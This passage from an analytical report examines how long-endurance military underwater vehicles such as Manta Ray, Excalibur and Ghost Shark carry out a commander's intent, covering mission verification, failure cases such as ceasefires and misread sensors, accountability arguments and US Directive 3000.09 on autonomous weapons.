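so each additional unit of reward is worth less than the one before. With γ = 0.5, a certain reward of 2 has a value of −0.25. An even chance of 0 or 4 has the same average reward but a value of about −0.53, so the planner prefers the certain one. With γ close to 1, it pays attention almost only to the average. Running the planner with different values of γ produces plans that take different amounts of risk.

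The researchers ran each of five plans ten times, with small random changes to the position of one tank.

| Plan | Length of route (meters) | Average time (seconds) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 25.23 | 293 | 1.92 |
| P2 | 47.48 | 297 | 1.8 |
| P3 | 63.73 | 322 | 0.17 |
| P4 | 34.19 | 294 | 0.02 |
| P5 | 57.73 | 305 | 0.1 |

They preferred P4, which takes a second longer than P1 on average but is much more predictable. The standard deviation is about 1.4 seconds for P1 and 0.14 seconds for P4. If the times follow a bell curve, P1 would miss a 295-second deadline about 7 percent of the time, and P4 almost never would. Without a deadline, P1 would usually be faster.

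The differences are too small to matter on most missions, so the experiment is better evidence for the method than for the ranking. Unlike the planner's simple model, the simulation did show that a route 9 meters longer took almost the same time, because the vehicle has to slow down near the tanks.

Ten runs are also too few to find uncommon failures. A plan that fails in one run out of ten will pass ten runs in a row about 35 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one run out of 100, planners need about 300 runs. The runs also have to vary the conditions that matter. Moving a tank slightly tests steering near obstacles, but runs for a three-week patrol would need to vary currents, hull growth, sensor faults and traffic.

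### Narrowing the gap to the sea

The checked model and the vehicle's software are less likely to differ if both are based on one description. BehaVerify does part of this by generating the model and the first version of the behavior tree's code from the same file. GRAVITAS goes further, because the vehicle plans with the model that PAT has checked.

Other software still has to turn the plan into movements. PAT may choose a sequence of locations, but a separate program draws a curve the vehicle can follow, and a controller moves the rudder. Bride and colleagues did not verify this translation, which depends on the hardware. A detailed simulation can test it under many conditions, and sea trials can show whether the simulation is realistic. If the simulated vehicle turns in 10 meters and the real one needs 15, the engineers should correct the simulation and repeat the checks that relied on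 it.

The vehicle can also test some of the assumptions behind a proof while at sea. Wei and colleagues propose connecting parts of an assurance case to live data, so that software can detect when an assumption no longer holds. For each important assumption in the strait-watching mission, planners could specify what the vehicle should measure and how it should respond if the assumption fails.

| Assumption behind the check | What the vehicle measures | Possible response |
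|---|---|---|
| Energy use is within 20 percent of the estimate | Battery level and distance covered | Recalculate the date of departure |
| The sonar can detect a cargo ship at 5,000 meters | Background noise and the sonar's self-test | Stay deep and postpone any surfacing |
| The position error is below 500 meters | The navigation software's error estimate | Get a fix before approaching a boundary |

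In Wei and colleagues' design, the software that evaluates the assurance case reports whether the case is still valid but does not control the vehicle, so another program has to act on the result. When no operator can read the report, it is useful only if planners chose the response before launch and checked it along with the rest of the plan.

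## What is publicly known of large military vehicles

Most methods for writing and checking missions come from researchers who publish their control software, such as MOOS-IvP and T-REX, and test it on small vehicles. Navies publish much less about the large vehicles that may one day operate for weeks on a commander's encoded intent. Outsiders know these vehicles mainly from press releases and trade magazines, which give sizes, distances and payloads but rarely describe what the software decided.

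The word "autonomy" adds to the difficulty. Furgolle (2026) explains in *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*, a study for the French think tank Ifri, that industry often uses it to mean how long a machine can run without outside help or more energy. Furgolle calls this endurance and separates it from mission autonomy, the ability to carry out a mission and adapt to events without new data or instructions. A vehicle can have plenty of endurance and little mission autonomy. An underwater glider may travel for weeks, but Furgolle places one on a planned route at only an intermediate level of mission autonomy, between a vehicle that a pilot steers through a cable and one that could match a human crew.

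Furgolle concluded in January 2026 that autonomous underwater vehicles "remain largely pre-programmed" and react to their surroundings within set limits. People still operate or supervise most of them. The study relies largely on public sources, so secret vehicles may be more advanced. The table covers three large vehicles that governments have released some information about.

| Vehicle | Endurance claimed | Autonomy demonstrated | Not disclosed in official announcements |
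|---|---|---|---|
| Manta Ray (US) | "Long-duration", with no figure | Unnamed "autonomy behaviors" on a scaled-down prototype | How long it has run without help, and what it can decide |
| Excalibur (UK) | Five days or 1,000 nautical miles, according to a trade magazine | Obeying operators in Australia while submerged in British waters | What it does when it loses contact |
| Ghost Shark (Australia) | No official figure, though the design it comes from has a demonstrated range of 2,000 nautical miles | Long voyages by that earlier design | How its mission software works |

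### Manta Ray

The US military research agency DARPA began the Manta Ray program in 2020 to develop large underwater vehicles that could carry payloads on long missions without anyone nearby to supply or repair them. DARPA (2021) lists the main research areas of the first phase as energy management, reliability, marine growth and corrosion, navigation, and obstacle avoidance. Most of these affect whether the vehicle survives the mission, and none requires software that represents the mission's purpose.

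DefenseScoop's *DARPA tests undersea Manta Ray drone prototype* explains that the program also covered ways of harvesting energy under water. An ordinary vehicle's battery sets a latest date for the trip home, even if the planners forget to. A vehicle that can recharge itself at sea has no such limit, so the commander would have to specify when the mission ends and what would justify ending it early.

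In September 2023, PacMar Technologies, one of the two remaining contractors, tested a scaled-down prototype off Oahu, Hawaii. According to DARPA (2023), the test checked the sensors, the vehicle's movement through the water and "key autonomy behaviors of the glider body". DARPA did not name these behaviors in its announcement, so they could be anything from holding a depth to choosing a route, although the reference to the glider body suggests basic control. The photographs show a first trip into the water, in which the team moved the control surfaces, switched on the thrusters and measured buoyancy. These checks are necessary before a long mission, but they provide little evidence about decisions at sea.

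The other contractor, Northrop Grumman, tested a full-scale vehicle off Southern California in February and March 2024. DARPA's *Manta Ray UUV Prototype Completes In-Water Testing* (2024) reports that the vehicle dived and maneuvered using buoyancy, propellers and control surfaces. Kyle Woerner, the program manager, said the tests showed the vehicle was ready to move toward real-world operations. His claim seems fair for propulsion and steering, but DARPA reported no result for mission autonomy and did not say how long any dive lasted.

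Northrop Grumman shipped the vehicle in sections from Maryland and assembled it in California. Woerner pointed out that shipping a vehicle to its operating area saves the energy it would otherwise use in transit. Shipping also leaves less time for the plan to go out of date between the commander's last instructions and the vehicle's arrival. A navy with a safe port near the operating area may find this easier than writing software that can deal with an outdated plan.

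Seabed hibernation, in which a vehicle rests on the bottom at low power until it is needed, would suit a program like this. But DARPA did not mention hibernation when it announced the 2021 contracts or either water test, so those announcements do not establish that Manta Ray can do it. The ability to hibernate would also be little evidence of mission autonomy. A vehicle with the 95 kilowatt-hours of Autosub's largest battery pack, drawing 10 watts at rest, could lie on the bottom for about 13 months and might only have to decide when to wake up.

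The choice of what wakes the vehicle could still matter a great deal. A timer is easy to check before launch, but it would wake the vehicle on the set date even if the commander no longer wanted the mission. A coded sound signal would let the commander choose the moment, if a transmitter could get close enough. Waking at the sound of a passing ship requires no message, but the software would have to identify which ships matter.

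DARPA (2021) says it always meant the program to feed technology into later Navy vehicles, so the lack of a finished mission system does not make it a failure. In May 2024, DARPA and the Navy were discussing further tests and a transfer of the technology, while PacMar continued to test its energy-harvesting system. The vehicle's status since then is unclear.

### Excalibur's trials

Britain has disclosed more about Excalibur, a 12-meter vehicle that the Plymouth company MSubs built in under three years. The navy named it in May 2025 and planned two years of sea trials, so the trials should run until about May 2027. The Royal Navy (2025) says Excalibur is a demonstrator and will not perform operational duties.

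Baird Maritime's *XV Excalibur* gives a range of 1,000 nautical miles or an endurance of five days. If both figures describe the same trip, the vehicle would average 8.3 knots, which is within Furgolle's usual cruising speed of 5 to 10 knots. However, New Atlas' *Royal Navy robotic sub controlled from 10,000 miles away* reports that the vehicle's speed, range and propulsion system are classified, so Baird Maritime's figures should be treated with some caution. If they are right, Excalibur would need extra batteries to complete a three-week patrol, and the design has room for them. The much smaller Autosub has stayed out seven times as long as Excalibur's five days. Excalibur is classed as extra-large because of its size, and does not necessarily have the endurance of "weeks or months" usually associated with that class.

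MarineAI supplied the autonomy software. Baird Maritime reports that it handles routing, tracks the vehicle's surroundings and controls its actuators and electrical systems, and that the vehicle can avoid obstacles in three dimensions. The magazine also says that continuous communication with support vessels will allow "fully informed autonomous decision-making". The strait-watching vehicle would not have that support and would have to make decisions with whatever information it had on board.

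In an exercise in the summer of 2025, operators in Australia controlled Excalibur while it was submerged in British waters, more than 10,000 miles away. The Royal Navy (2025) dates the exercise to July and describes it as a test of communication and of the two navies' ability to operate each other's vehicles. *Atlantic Bastion plans advancing*, a British government account of the program, dates it to August.

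Ordinary networks can carry a command from Australia to Britain in well under a second, so the distance is less impressive than it sounds. The difficult part is getting the command from the surface to the submerged vehicle. Furgolle lists several ways to do this, including a buoy, a telescopic mast and an antenna towed at shallow depth. The Royal Navy did not identify the method in its announcement. Knowing it would help show whether operators could reach the vehicle in the open ocean or only near a British base with equipment already in place.

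The announcement also leaves unclear what "control" involved. The operators may have sent headings and depths for the vehicle to follow, or they may have sent a task, such as searching an area, and left the software to work out the route. The second would be better evidence of mission autonomy. In both cases, though, people chose what the vehicle should do during the exercise, so the exercise is good evidence that it can be directed remotely but almost no evidence that it can act independently.

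A commander who can reach a submerged vehicle even once a week could correct a bad plan before it ruined a three-week patrol. But a link that works in an exercise may fail in war, when an opponent is trying to jam it or find the vehicle by its transmissions. Planners would still need to decide before launch what the vehicle does if the weekly message never comes.

Britain's Submarine Delivery Agency formally handed Excalibur to the navy in December 2025, though the navy had already spoken of taking ownership at the naming ceremony in May. *Atlantic Bastion plans advancing* (2025) reports that the vehicle completed many acceptance trials and exceeded several of its design specifications, but does not name them. The project's stated aim is to "build trust in Autonomy", and the agency will keep helping the navy learn how to introduce autonomy into operational use, so the navy has not yet settled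 how far it can trust the software.

The same account describes a trial of an optical atomic clock aboard Excalibur, the first at sea in an underwater vessel. More accurate timekeeping should make the vehicle less dependent on outside signals and let it stay submerged for longer. Longer periods out of contact would make good onboard decisions more important, but the clock does not help the vehicle choose between staying hidden and sending a warning.

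The torpedo launch of September 2026 also supports only narrow conclusions. Allison (2026) reports in *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* that Excalibur launched an exercise torpedo at a British test range on September 13. The work focused on the connections between the weapon and the vehicle, testing whether mechanical parts, electrical systems and software from two countries would work together. The next stage, Project CUTLASS, will use a different vehicle, Anduril's Dive-XL, and will examine command and control as well as payloads, according to Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026). Results from that stage could show more about how a commander's wishes reach the vehicle.

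### A warning from Excalibur's software supplier

In RINA's *Autonomy as a capability multiplier*, MarineAI's director of engineering, Oliver Thompson, describes the "genie problem". An operator gives an instruction that seems precise, and the system follows it literally, with results the operator did not expect. The strait-watching vehicle that keeps listening to an empty channel is an example.

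Thompson thinks people should supervise the software, letting it analyze information and propose options but keeping the authority to act themselves. The software can have more freedom in navigation and collision avoidance because these are fairly well-defined problems with established rules. Choosing and managing the mission's tasks takes more complex judgment, so the software often can't be allowed to act alone.

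These remarks are about naval autonomy in general, mostly on surface ships, and do not describe Excalibur's settings. They still pose a problem for long silent patrols. Under Thompson's division, the vehicle could steer itself home around a fishing fleet, but a person should approve a move to another channel. A submerged vehicle risks revealing itself if it transmits a request for approval, so the commander has to approve such moves before launch or do without them.

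One argument against Thompson's view is that close supervision can also fail. Distant operators may have old information, and a vehicle that waits for permission may miss the event it was sent to observe. A commander might reasonably prefer a vehicle that makes the right choice nine times in ten to one that always waits. But a navy would need trials that measured how often the choice was right, and neither the exercise with Australia nor the torpedo launch did that.

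Britain now has a chance to ask for such trials. *Britain calls in industry for fleet of drone submarines* (Allison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Royal Navy invited companies to register interest in a new extra-large vehicle, the Type 93, before setting any requirement. A requirement for "30 days of autonomous operation" would be ambiguous, because a vehicle on a fixed route could meet it. The navy could set one figure for time at sea and another for time without new instructions, and list the events that the vehicle must handle during that second period.

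### Ghost Shark and the vehicle it comes from

Australia has moved beyond a demonstrator and is spending A$1.7 billion on a fleet of Ghost Sharks, part of up to A$5.8 billion for uncrewed undersea warfare over the decade, according to the Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026). The ministers said the factory was delivering the vehicles to the navy at an increasing rate. They gave no endurance figure and did not explain how the vehicle's autonomy works.

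Anduril based Ghost Shark on its Dive-XL, according to Cowan's *Anduril Australia set to deliver first Ghost Shark AUV*, so outsiders can learn a little about Ghost Shark from the Dive-XL. Anduril (2024) announced that a Dive-XL had completed a 100-hour voyage, which it called the longest for a vehicle of this class, and planned a fully submerged mission of 1,000 nautical miles for the first half of 2025. RINA's *The extra-large AUV* gives the Dive-XL's maximum demonstrated range as 2,000 nautical miles. When the US Navy chose Anduril for its own large vehicle in March 2026, the company had just finished what Fletcher describes as the longest demonstration yet by a vehicle of this size.

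The 100 hours and the 2,000 miles cannot describe the same voyage, because that would require an average of 20 knots, far too fast for a vehicle of this kind. RINA also reports that Anduril's underwater vehicles have together covered 42,355 kilometers in 6,752 hours, an average of about 3.4 knots. At that speed, the 100-hour voyage would cover about 340 nautical miles, and 2,000 miles would take nearly 25 days. The average includes smaller vehicles, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that the design can stay at sea for weeks.

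A fully submerged mission would be more informative than distance alone, because operators have few ways to correct a vehicle that never surfaces. At 3.4 knots, 1,000 nautical miles would take about 12 days. But as with the HUGIN Endurance's long mission, an outsider would still need to know what went wrong and how the software responded.

Baird Maritime's endurance and depth figures for Ghost Shark were probably copied from those for Dive-LD, a different Anduril vehicle. *Ghost Shark* notes that detailed specifications are secret, but also states that the vehicle can operate for up to 10 days at depths of 6,000 meters. Janes gives the same two figures for Dive-LD. RINA puts Dive-XL's depth at "beyond 200m", and a vehicle built for 6,000 meters would need a very different structure.

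### Payloads that make a misreading more costly

On October 19, 2026, Australian officials revealed payloads for Ghost Shark, including sea mines, supply caches and uncrewed aircraft. They had previously spoken only of broad roles, such as intelligence, surveillance and strike (Luck, 2026, *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities*). Arthur (2026), in *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads*, still describes officials as "furtive" about how they will use the vehicle.

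If a vehicle on a listening patrol misreads its commander's intent, it may lose recordings or give away its position. Those errors are serious, but the vehicle can often resume listening afterward. If it releases a payload, it generally can't take it back, and the consequences may affect people who had no part in the mission.

**Supply caches.** A commander might order the vehicle to leave a container at a certain position on day 12. The purpose is to supply a group of people. If the group has moved, the vehicle can carry out the order perfectly and still leave them without supplies, or leave the container for an opponent to find. A navigation error built up over 1,000 nautical miles of dead reckoning could have the same result.

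A sea mine stays dangerous after the vehicle that laid it has left, and the reason for laying it may disappear while the vehicle is still on its way. Suppose the two sides agree to a ceasefire on day 9 and the vehicle is due to lay its mines on day 12. A human captain who heard the news would stop, but the submerged vehicle may not receive it, and its sensors would detect no change.

Planners therefore have to decide what the vehicle should do if it receives no message. If it may proceed unless someone cancels the order, a failed link could result in unwanted mines. If it must first receive a fresh confirmation, a failed link cancels the mission, so an opponent can stop it by blocking the signal. Requiring confirmation is much safer for payloads that nobody can recall, but it forces the vehicle to make contact when secrecy may matter most.

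**Uncrewed aircraft.** *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes video of a 12-tube launcher and two masts that the vehicle can raise. Launching aircraft reveals that something is in the water below. If a mission ranks secrecy first but includes a launch, the commander should state when secrecy stops being the priority. If one of the masts carries an antenna, the vehicle could use it to request confirmation before a launch, at some additional risk of detection.

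A navy that moves from one vehicle to many also needs stronger evidence about rare failures. If software misread its orders on one mission in 100, a single demonstrator might never show the problem, but a fleet that carried out 200 missions a year would have about two such errors annually. The evidence has to come from missions in which the software had real choices to make.

### Orca

Furgolle uses Orca, the US Navy's first extra-large vehicle, as an example of the largest size class, which starts at about 10 tons. This account does not show how Orca's mission autonomy works, what the Navy has demonstrated with it, or how much the Navy has disclosed.

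That gap is not evidence that Orca depends on fixed scripts or that its software is unusually advanced. The Navy's move away from Orca does not settle the question either, because a navy can drop a vehicle with good software over cost, delays or a change of plans.

### A common format for orders

Some public work concerns how orders reach the vehicle. Furgolle describes a US Navy effort, the Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture, to give its uncrewed vessels a common software structure that engineers can extend. NATO has a similar aim with its draft standard STANAG 4817, which covers how commanders assign tasks to uncrewed vehicles and how the vehicles report back. Participants used the standard during trials in the Baltic Sea and NATO's annual exercises off Portugal, and changed it substantially as a result.

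A common format would let a commander send the same task to vehicles from different builders, and would give reviewers one language to learn. It could also limit what the commander can express. If the format has a field for a patrol area but none for the reason behind the patrol, that reason will not reach the vehicle. Two vehicles may also interpret the same task differently. One builder's software might treat "avoid detection" as a minimum distance from ships, and another's as a limit on speed and noise. Each navy would therefore have to test the format with every type of vehicle, even if every message passed its checks.

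### What navies could publish

Navies have good reasons to keep mission software secret, because an opponent who knew a vehicle's rules could exploit them. Vehicles can also be captured. Furgolle cites China's 2016 seizure of a US Navy underwater vehicle close to the American ship operating it. A captured vehicle might contain its commander's priorities and limits in a form an analyst could read.

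A navy could still release figures that separate endurance from autonomy without revealing any rules:

- the longest period the vehicle went without receiving an instruction
- the number of unplanned events in that period
- how often the vehicle's response matched what its commander would have wanted
- how often people had to step in

To produce the last two figures, officers could review the vehicle's log after the mission and judge each choice, as the battalion commanders judged their subordinates' plans in Shattuck's experiment. An opponent would learn little from a claim of "25 days at sea, 20 of them without instructions, with 14 unplanned events and 12 acceptable responses." A parliament or an allied navy would learn far more from it than from a distance record.

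## Where intent fixed before launch runs out

A commander approves a vehicle's orders based on what people know on launch day. Over a three-week patrol, those orders can stop serving the commander in at least five ways. The table rates five possible remedies for each.

| What goes wrong | More branches | Better sensing | Onboard planner | Expiry date on orders | Narrower mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
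| An event nobody foresaw | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Limits the harm | Yes |
| A foreseen event that the sensors misread | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Two instructions that conflict without a ranking | Yes, if someone finds the conflict | No | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| A purpose that changed after launch | Only if a message arrives | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| A fallback that is itself harmful | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Can make it worse | Yes |

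A narrower mission helps in every case, but the commander gets less out of the vehicle.

### An event nobody foresaw

In the second week of an autonomous vehicle's patrol, a friendly submarine has an accident nearby and its emergency beacon starts to ping. The vehicle's hydrophone picks up the signal clearly. The software compares it with a library of ship noises, finds no match and stores it with the other unidentified sounds. The vehicle continues its patrol for 12 days. A human crew would have tried to help, even without an order that covered the situation.

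The hydrophone worked, so better sensing would not have helped. Planners can add a branch for distress beacons before the next patrol, but that is too late for this one. To cover other surprises, they could program the vehicle to surface and report any sound it cannot identify. If it records 200 sounds a day and the software wrongly flags one ordinary sound in 10,000, the chance of at least one needless surfacing over 21 days is about 34 percent.

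A planner would have helped only if its model had linked the beacon to a useful action. An expiry date would have ended the patrol sooner, though probably not soon enough to help the submarine's crew. With a shorter patrol or daily contact, a person might have heard the recording in time.

### A foreseen event that the sensors misread

The planners expect fishing nets, so they write a branch for them. If the motor is running normally but the vehicle's speed over the seabed stays below 0.1 meters per second for ten minutes, the software classifies the vehicle as caught in a net and makes it drop a weight and surface. On day 6, the vehicle is moving through the water at 0.8 meters per second against a tidal current of the same speed. Its speed over the seabed falls to zero, so it drops the weight and surfaces, where it can be seen.

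More branches would not help, because the people who planned the mission had already written the right one and the vehicle took it at the wrong time. Planning software would have started from the same false assumption about the net. Even an extra sensor might not show whether the vehicle was caught. A flow meter on the hull would read 0.8 meters per second whether the vehicle was holding its own place against the current or a net was holding it there.

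Stopping the motor for a minute would be a better test, because a free vehicle will drift about 48 meters downstream, while one held by an anchored net will hardly move. Planners could also narrow the mission by keeping the vehicle out of channels where the current can match its speed.

### Two instructions that conflict without a ranking

One instruction forbids the vehicle from transmitting during the patrol. Another requires it to report if its position error exceeds 5 kilometers, so that friendly submarines can keep clear of it. On day 9, the estimated error reaches 5.2 kilometers.

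When the intent fixed before launch doesn't settle what the vehicle should do, the vehicle will still do something. Its action may depend on which test comes first in a script, on a weight or a mode rule in MOOS-IvP, or, in a planner, on which instruction an engineer entered as an absolute rule.

The software already has the relevant facts, so better sensing would not help. Planners could add a branch to settle this conflict if they found the conflict before launch, but 20 instructions make 190 pairs, so they need software to search for conflicts. They could also ask the commander to rank all 20 instructions in a single list, which would settle every pair. Holder reports that soldiers relate easily to priorities of this kind, such as whether to keep contact with the enemy or rescue a comrade when a rescue could endanger others. A strict ranking can be too crude, though, because it requires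 the vehicle to avoid even a trivial breach of one instruction at the expense of a disastrous breach of the next.

A planner might satisfy both instructions by having the vehicle raise an antenna and receive a satellite fix, which requires no transmission and would bring the error back below 5 kilometers. This is acceptable only if the commander meant to forbid only transmissions. If the aim was to stay hidden, raising an antenna above the water might be almost as bad as transmitting.

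### A purpose that changed after launch

A ceasefire can make the orders for a listening patrol out of date, just as it can for a mine-laying mission. Suppose the two sides promise to withdraw their naval forces from the strait by day 12, but the vehicle receives no message and keeps listening until day 21. The vehicle is working correctly, but after day 12 its presence breaks the agreement, and its discovery could endanger the ceasefire.

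A branch for a ceasefire is useless unless the news reaches the vehicle. Its sensors might detect fewer warships, but many other things could explain that. A planner could even make matters worse by rearranging the patrol to preserve listening days that the commander no longer wants.

The most useful remedy is an expiry date, after which an instruction is no longer valid unless someone renews it. Permission to release a payload might last two days, for example, and permission to listen two weeks. The instruction to come home should never expire, or the vehicle could end up with no valid orders.

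Planners can estimate how much an expiry date would help. If the purpose changes at a constant rate of *μ* per day and the orders last *T* days, the vehicle spends an average of

*T* − (1 − *e*^(−*μT*)) / *μ*

days following outdated orders. With a rate of 0.01 per day, the average is 2.1 days for 21-day orders and 0.24 days for 7-day orders. Orders that last three times as long therefore bring almost nine times the exposure. The average also hides how uneven the risk is. The purpose stays the same in about four patrols out of five, and in the fifth, the vehicle follows outdated orders for an average of 11 days.

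Renewing the orders every week of a three-week patrol would cut the average to about 0.7 days if every message got through. If no message can reach the vehicle, a seven-day limit loses two-thirds of the listening time, usually needlessly, because the purpose of most patrols would not have changed. The commander has to decide whether the protection justifies that loss.

Holder describes a related proposal by Neely for forces that share a computer network. A stable, long-term statement of intent would cover the whole operation, including any gaps in contact, and commanders would add shorter-term statements as the situation changed. A submerged vehicle might go weeks between updates, so its long-term statement would need an expiry date as well.

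### A fallback that is itself harmful

To prevent capture, planners have a vehicle sink itself if it misses two daily renewal signals in a row. Each signal has a 5 percent chance of being missed. If the misses are independent, a healthy vehicle has about a 5 percent chance of destroying itself and its recordings over 21 days. Requiring three misses in a row would reduce the chance to about 0.2 percent. But if the transmitter on shore broke down for several days, every vehicle that relied on it would sink under either rule.

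Expiry dates risk this failure because the vehicle needs a fallback for when its orders run out. More branches can help if they put reversible actions first. For example, the vehicle could wait in deep water, then go to a recovery area, and sink itself only if someone tried to seize it. A self-test could rule out a fault in the vehicle's receiver, and a planner could choose a fallback to suit the vehicle's location. Planners can also restrict the mission to places where at least one fallback is safe.

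### Can a commander answer for the vehicle?

If one of these failures causes harm, somebody has to answer for it. Brutzman and colleagues think the people who review a vehicle's mission graph, the branching table drawn as goals joined by arrows, can do so. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Commanders answer for what they can foresee.
2. A reviewed mission graph lets them foresee the vehicle's course.
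3. They can therefore answer for the vehicle.

The researchers base the first premise partly on vicarious liability, the legal principle that makes one party responsible for another's actions, as an employer may be for an employee's. They hold operators responsible for harmful outcomes the operators could have prevented. If the operators had good reason to trust a behavior that proves faulty, the manufacturer or programmer may be responsible instead.

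They also write that anyone who deploys a vehicle capable of lethal action is liable for what it does, "even if unforeseen". This seems to contradict the first premise, but both can hold if the operator could have foreseen the outcome and failed to. The submarine accident is a borderline case because the planners did not think of it, but submarines have sunk before and a more careful team might have included it.

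Military practice holds commanders responsible for how their forces behave even when they cannot direct them, and naval commanders often answer for ships they have little contact with. By that standard, a commander is responsible for the vehicle no matter how little anyone could foresee about its behavior, though foresight still matters in deciding how much blame is fair.

**Foresight and the mission graph.** The second premise is weaker, mainly because the graph lists the outcomes of tasks rather than states of the world, and one outcome can cover very different situations. A reviewer can still follow every arrow on a small graph and learn which goal comes after each outcome.

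Suppose there is an even chance that an object is in Area A, and the vehicle's search has a 0.8 probability of detecting it if it is there. If the search finds nothing, there is still a one-in-six chance that the object is there. The graph has a single "failure" arrow for both an empty area and a missed object. Similarly, a day of listening counts as a success whether it comes before or after the ceasefire.

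Brutzman and colleagues reply that the graph also includes the mission's constraints, many of which describe the world, such as the distance to the nearest ship. If a behavior goes wrong or runs out of time, the goal fails, and the graph already has an arrow for failure. The researchers make the people who write the orders responsible for covering everything else.

The reply works for problems the vehicle reports as failures or violations. It does not cover a false success, such as a sample taken from the wrong place, or an event outside the listed constraints. Reviewers could find an unranked conflict or a harmful fallback in the orders themselves, but they could catch a misread event only if they also questioned the sensors' accuracy. The submarine accident and the ceasefire would not appear on the graph.

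The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that a commander can answer for the decision to launch, including the choice of area, the length of the mission and the quality of the review. Launching a vehicle into a crowded strait with orders that suit an empty one is a mistake, even if nobody could have predicted which ship the vehicle would meet. The conclusion is strongest for short missions in familiar waters, where an outcome on the graph closely matches what happened.

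### Sparrow and Arkin on lethal robots

Brutzman and colleagues contrast two views of lethal military robots. Rob Sparrow, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, considers their use inherently unethical because nobody can hold a robot accountable. By their account, Ronald Arkin accepts Sparrow's premises but thinks that if a machine can make a lethal decision more reliably than a person, it would be unethical not to use it.

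The researchers agree with Sparrow that a robot cannot bear moral responsibility, but say that a human must bear it instead. This is convincing only if the human could foresee enough for that responsibility to be meaningful. On a long mission, the graph omits much of what might happen, so Sparrow's objection becomes somewhat persuasive again.

Arkin's view depends on comparing machine decisions with human ones, and navies have not published such a comparison for their large underwater vehicles. It would also have to cover the whole mission, because software might identify a warship more reliably than a tired officer and still attack it three days after a ceasefire. A submerged human crew might miss the news too, so a fair comparison would measure how often the software and the crew would each act on outdated orders.

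### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy on these questions is in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires testing to provide enough confidence that a weapon system will match their intentions in two ways:

- The system completes an engagement within a period, an area and other limits consistent with what the commander and operator intended.
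- If it cannot, it ends the engagement or obtains further input from an operator before continuing.

A vehicle out of contact usually cannot get that input, so it must be able to stop on its own. The time limit also sets when the vehicle's permission to use force ends.

The 2023 text is stricter than the 2012 original, which mentioned only the timeframe. It adds the area and other limits, and changes "seek" more input to "obtain" it. Under the current wording, a vehicle that surfaces, asks for instructions and receives no reply would have to stop, because it has sought input without obtaining it.

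Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. In the first review, they verify that the design meets the requirement on intentions, and that the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. The deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Defense Department to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent.

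The directive leaves gaps for long underwater missions. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to a vehicle that only monitors a strait. It also excludes mines and has no specific rule for an uncrewed vehicle that lays them.

Another problem is that an operator may select a target weeks before the vehicle finds it. The department classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, which can include a particular flotilla. An order to attack any submarine of a certain type would not qualify. Read literally, the definition could exempt a vehicle from the senior reviews even if it spent weeks hunting a flotilla that someone chose before launch. The requirement to match the commander's intentions would still apply, but the reason for choosing the target might no longer hold by the time the vehicle found it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s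 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes broader disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means.

The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend" as targets. It does not specify when that intent is judged, which matters in the ceasefire case. If a vehicle attacks a ship that its commander selected before the ceasefire, the commander intended the attack at launch but no longer does. A short time limit would make this situation less likely.

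CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered an update to these rules within 90 days, by September 3, and annual reviews afterward. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update. A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgment.

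Congress may add its own requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a defense bill that a Senate committee finished drafting in June. The bill would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, intervention or termination, and manual control through a fail-safe. The weapons would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data. An armed vehicle submerged for weeks without contact could hardly meet those conditions if they applied throughout the mission. The Navy would have to maintain a link, keep the weapon disabled until an operator made contact, or persuade regulators that approval before launch counts as supervision.
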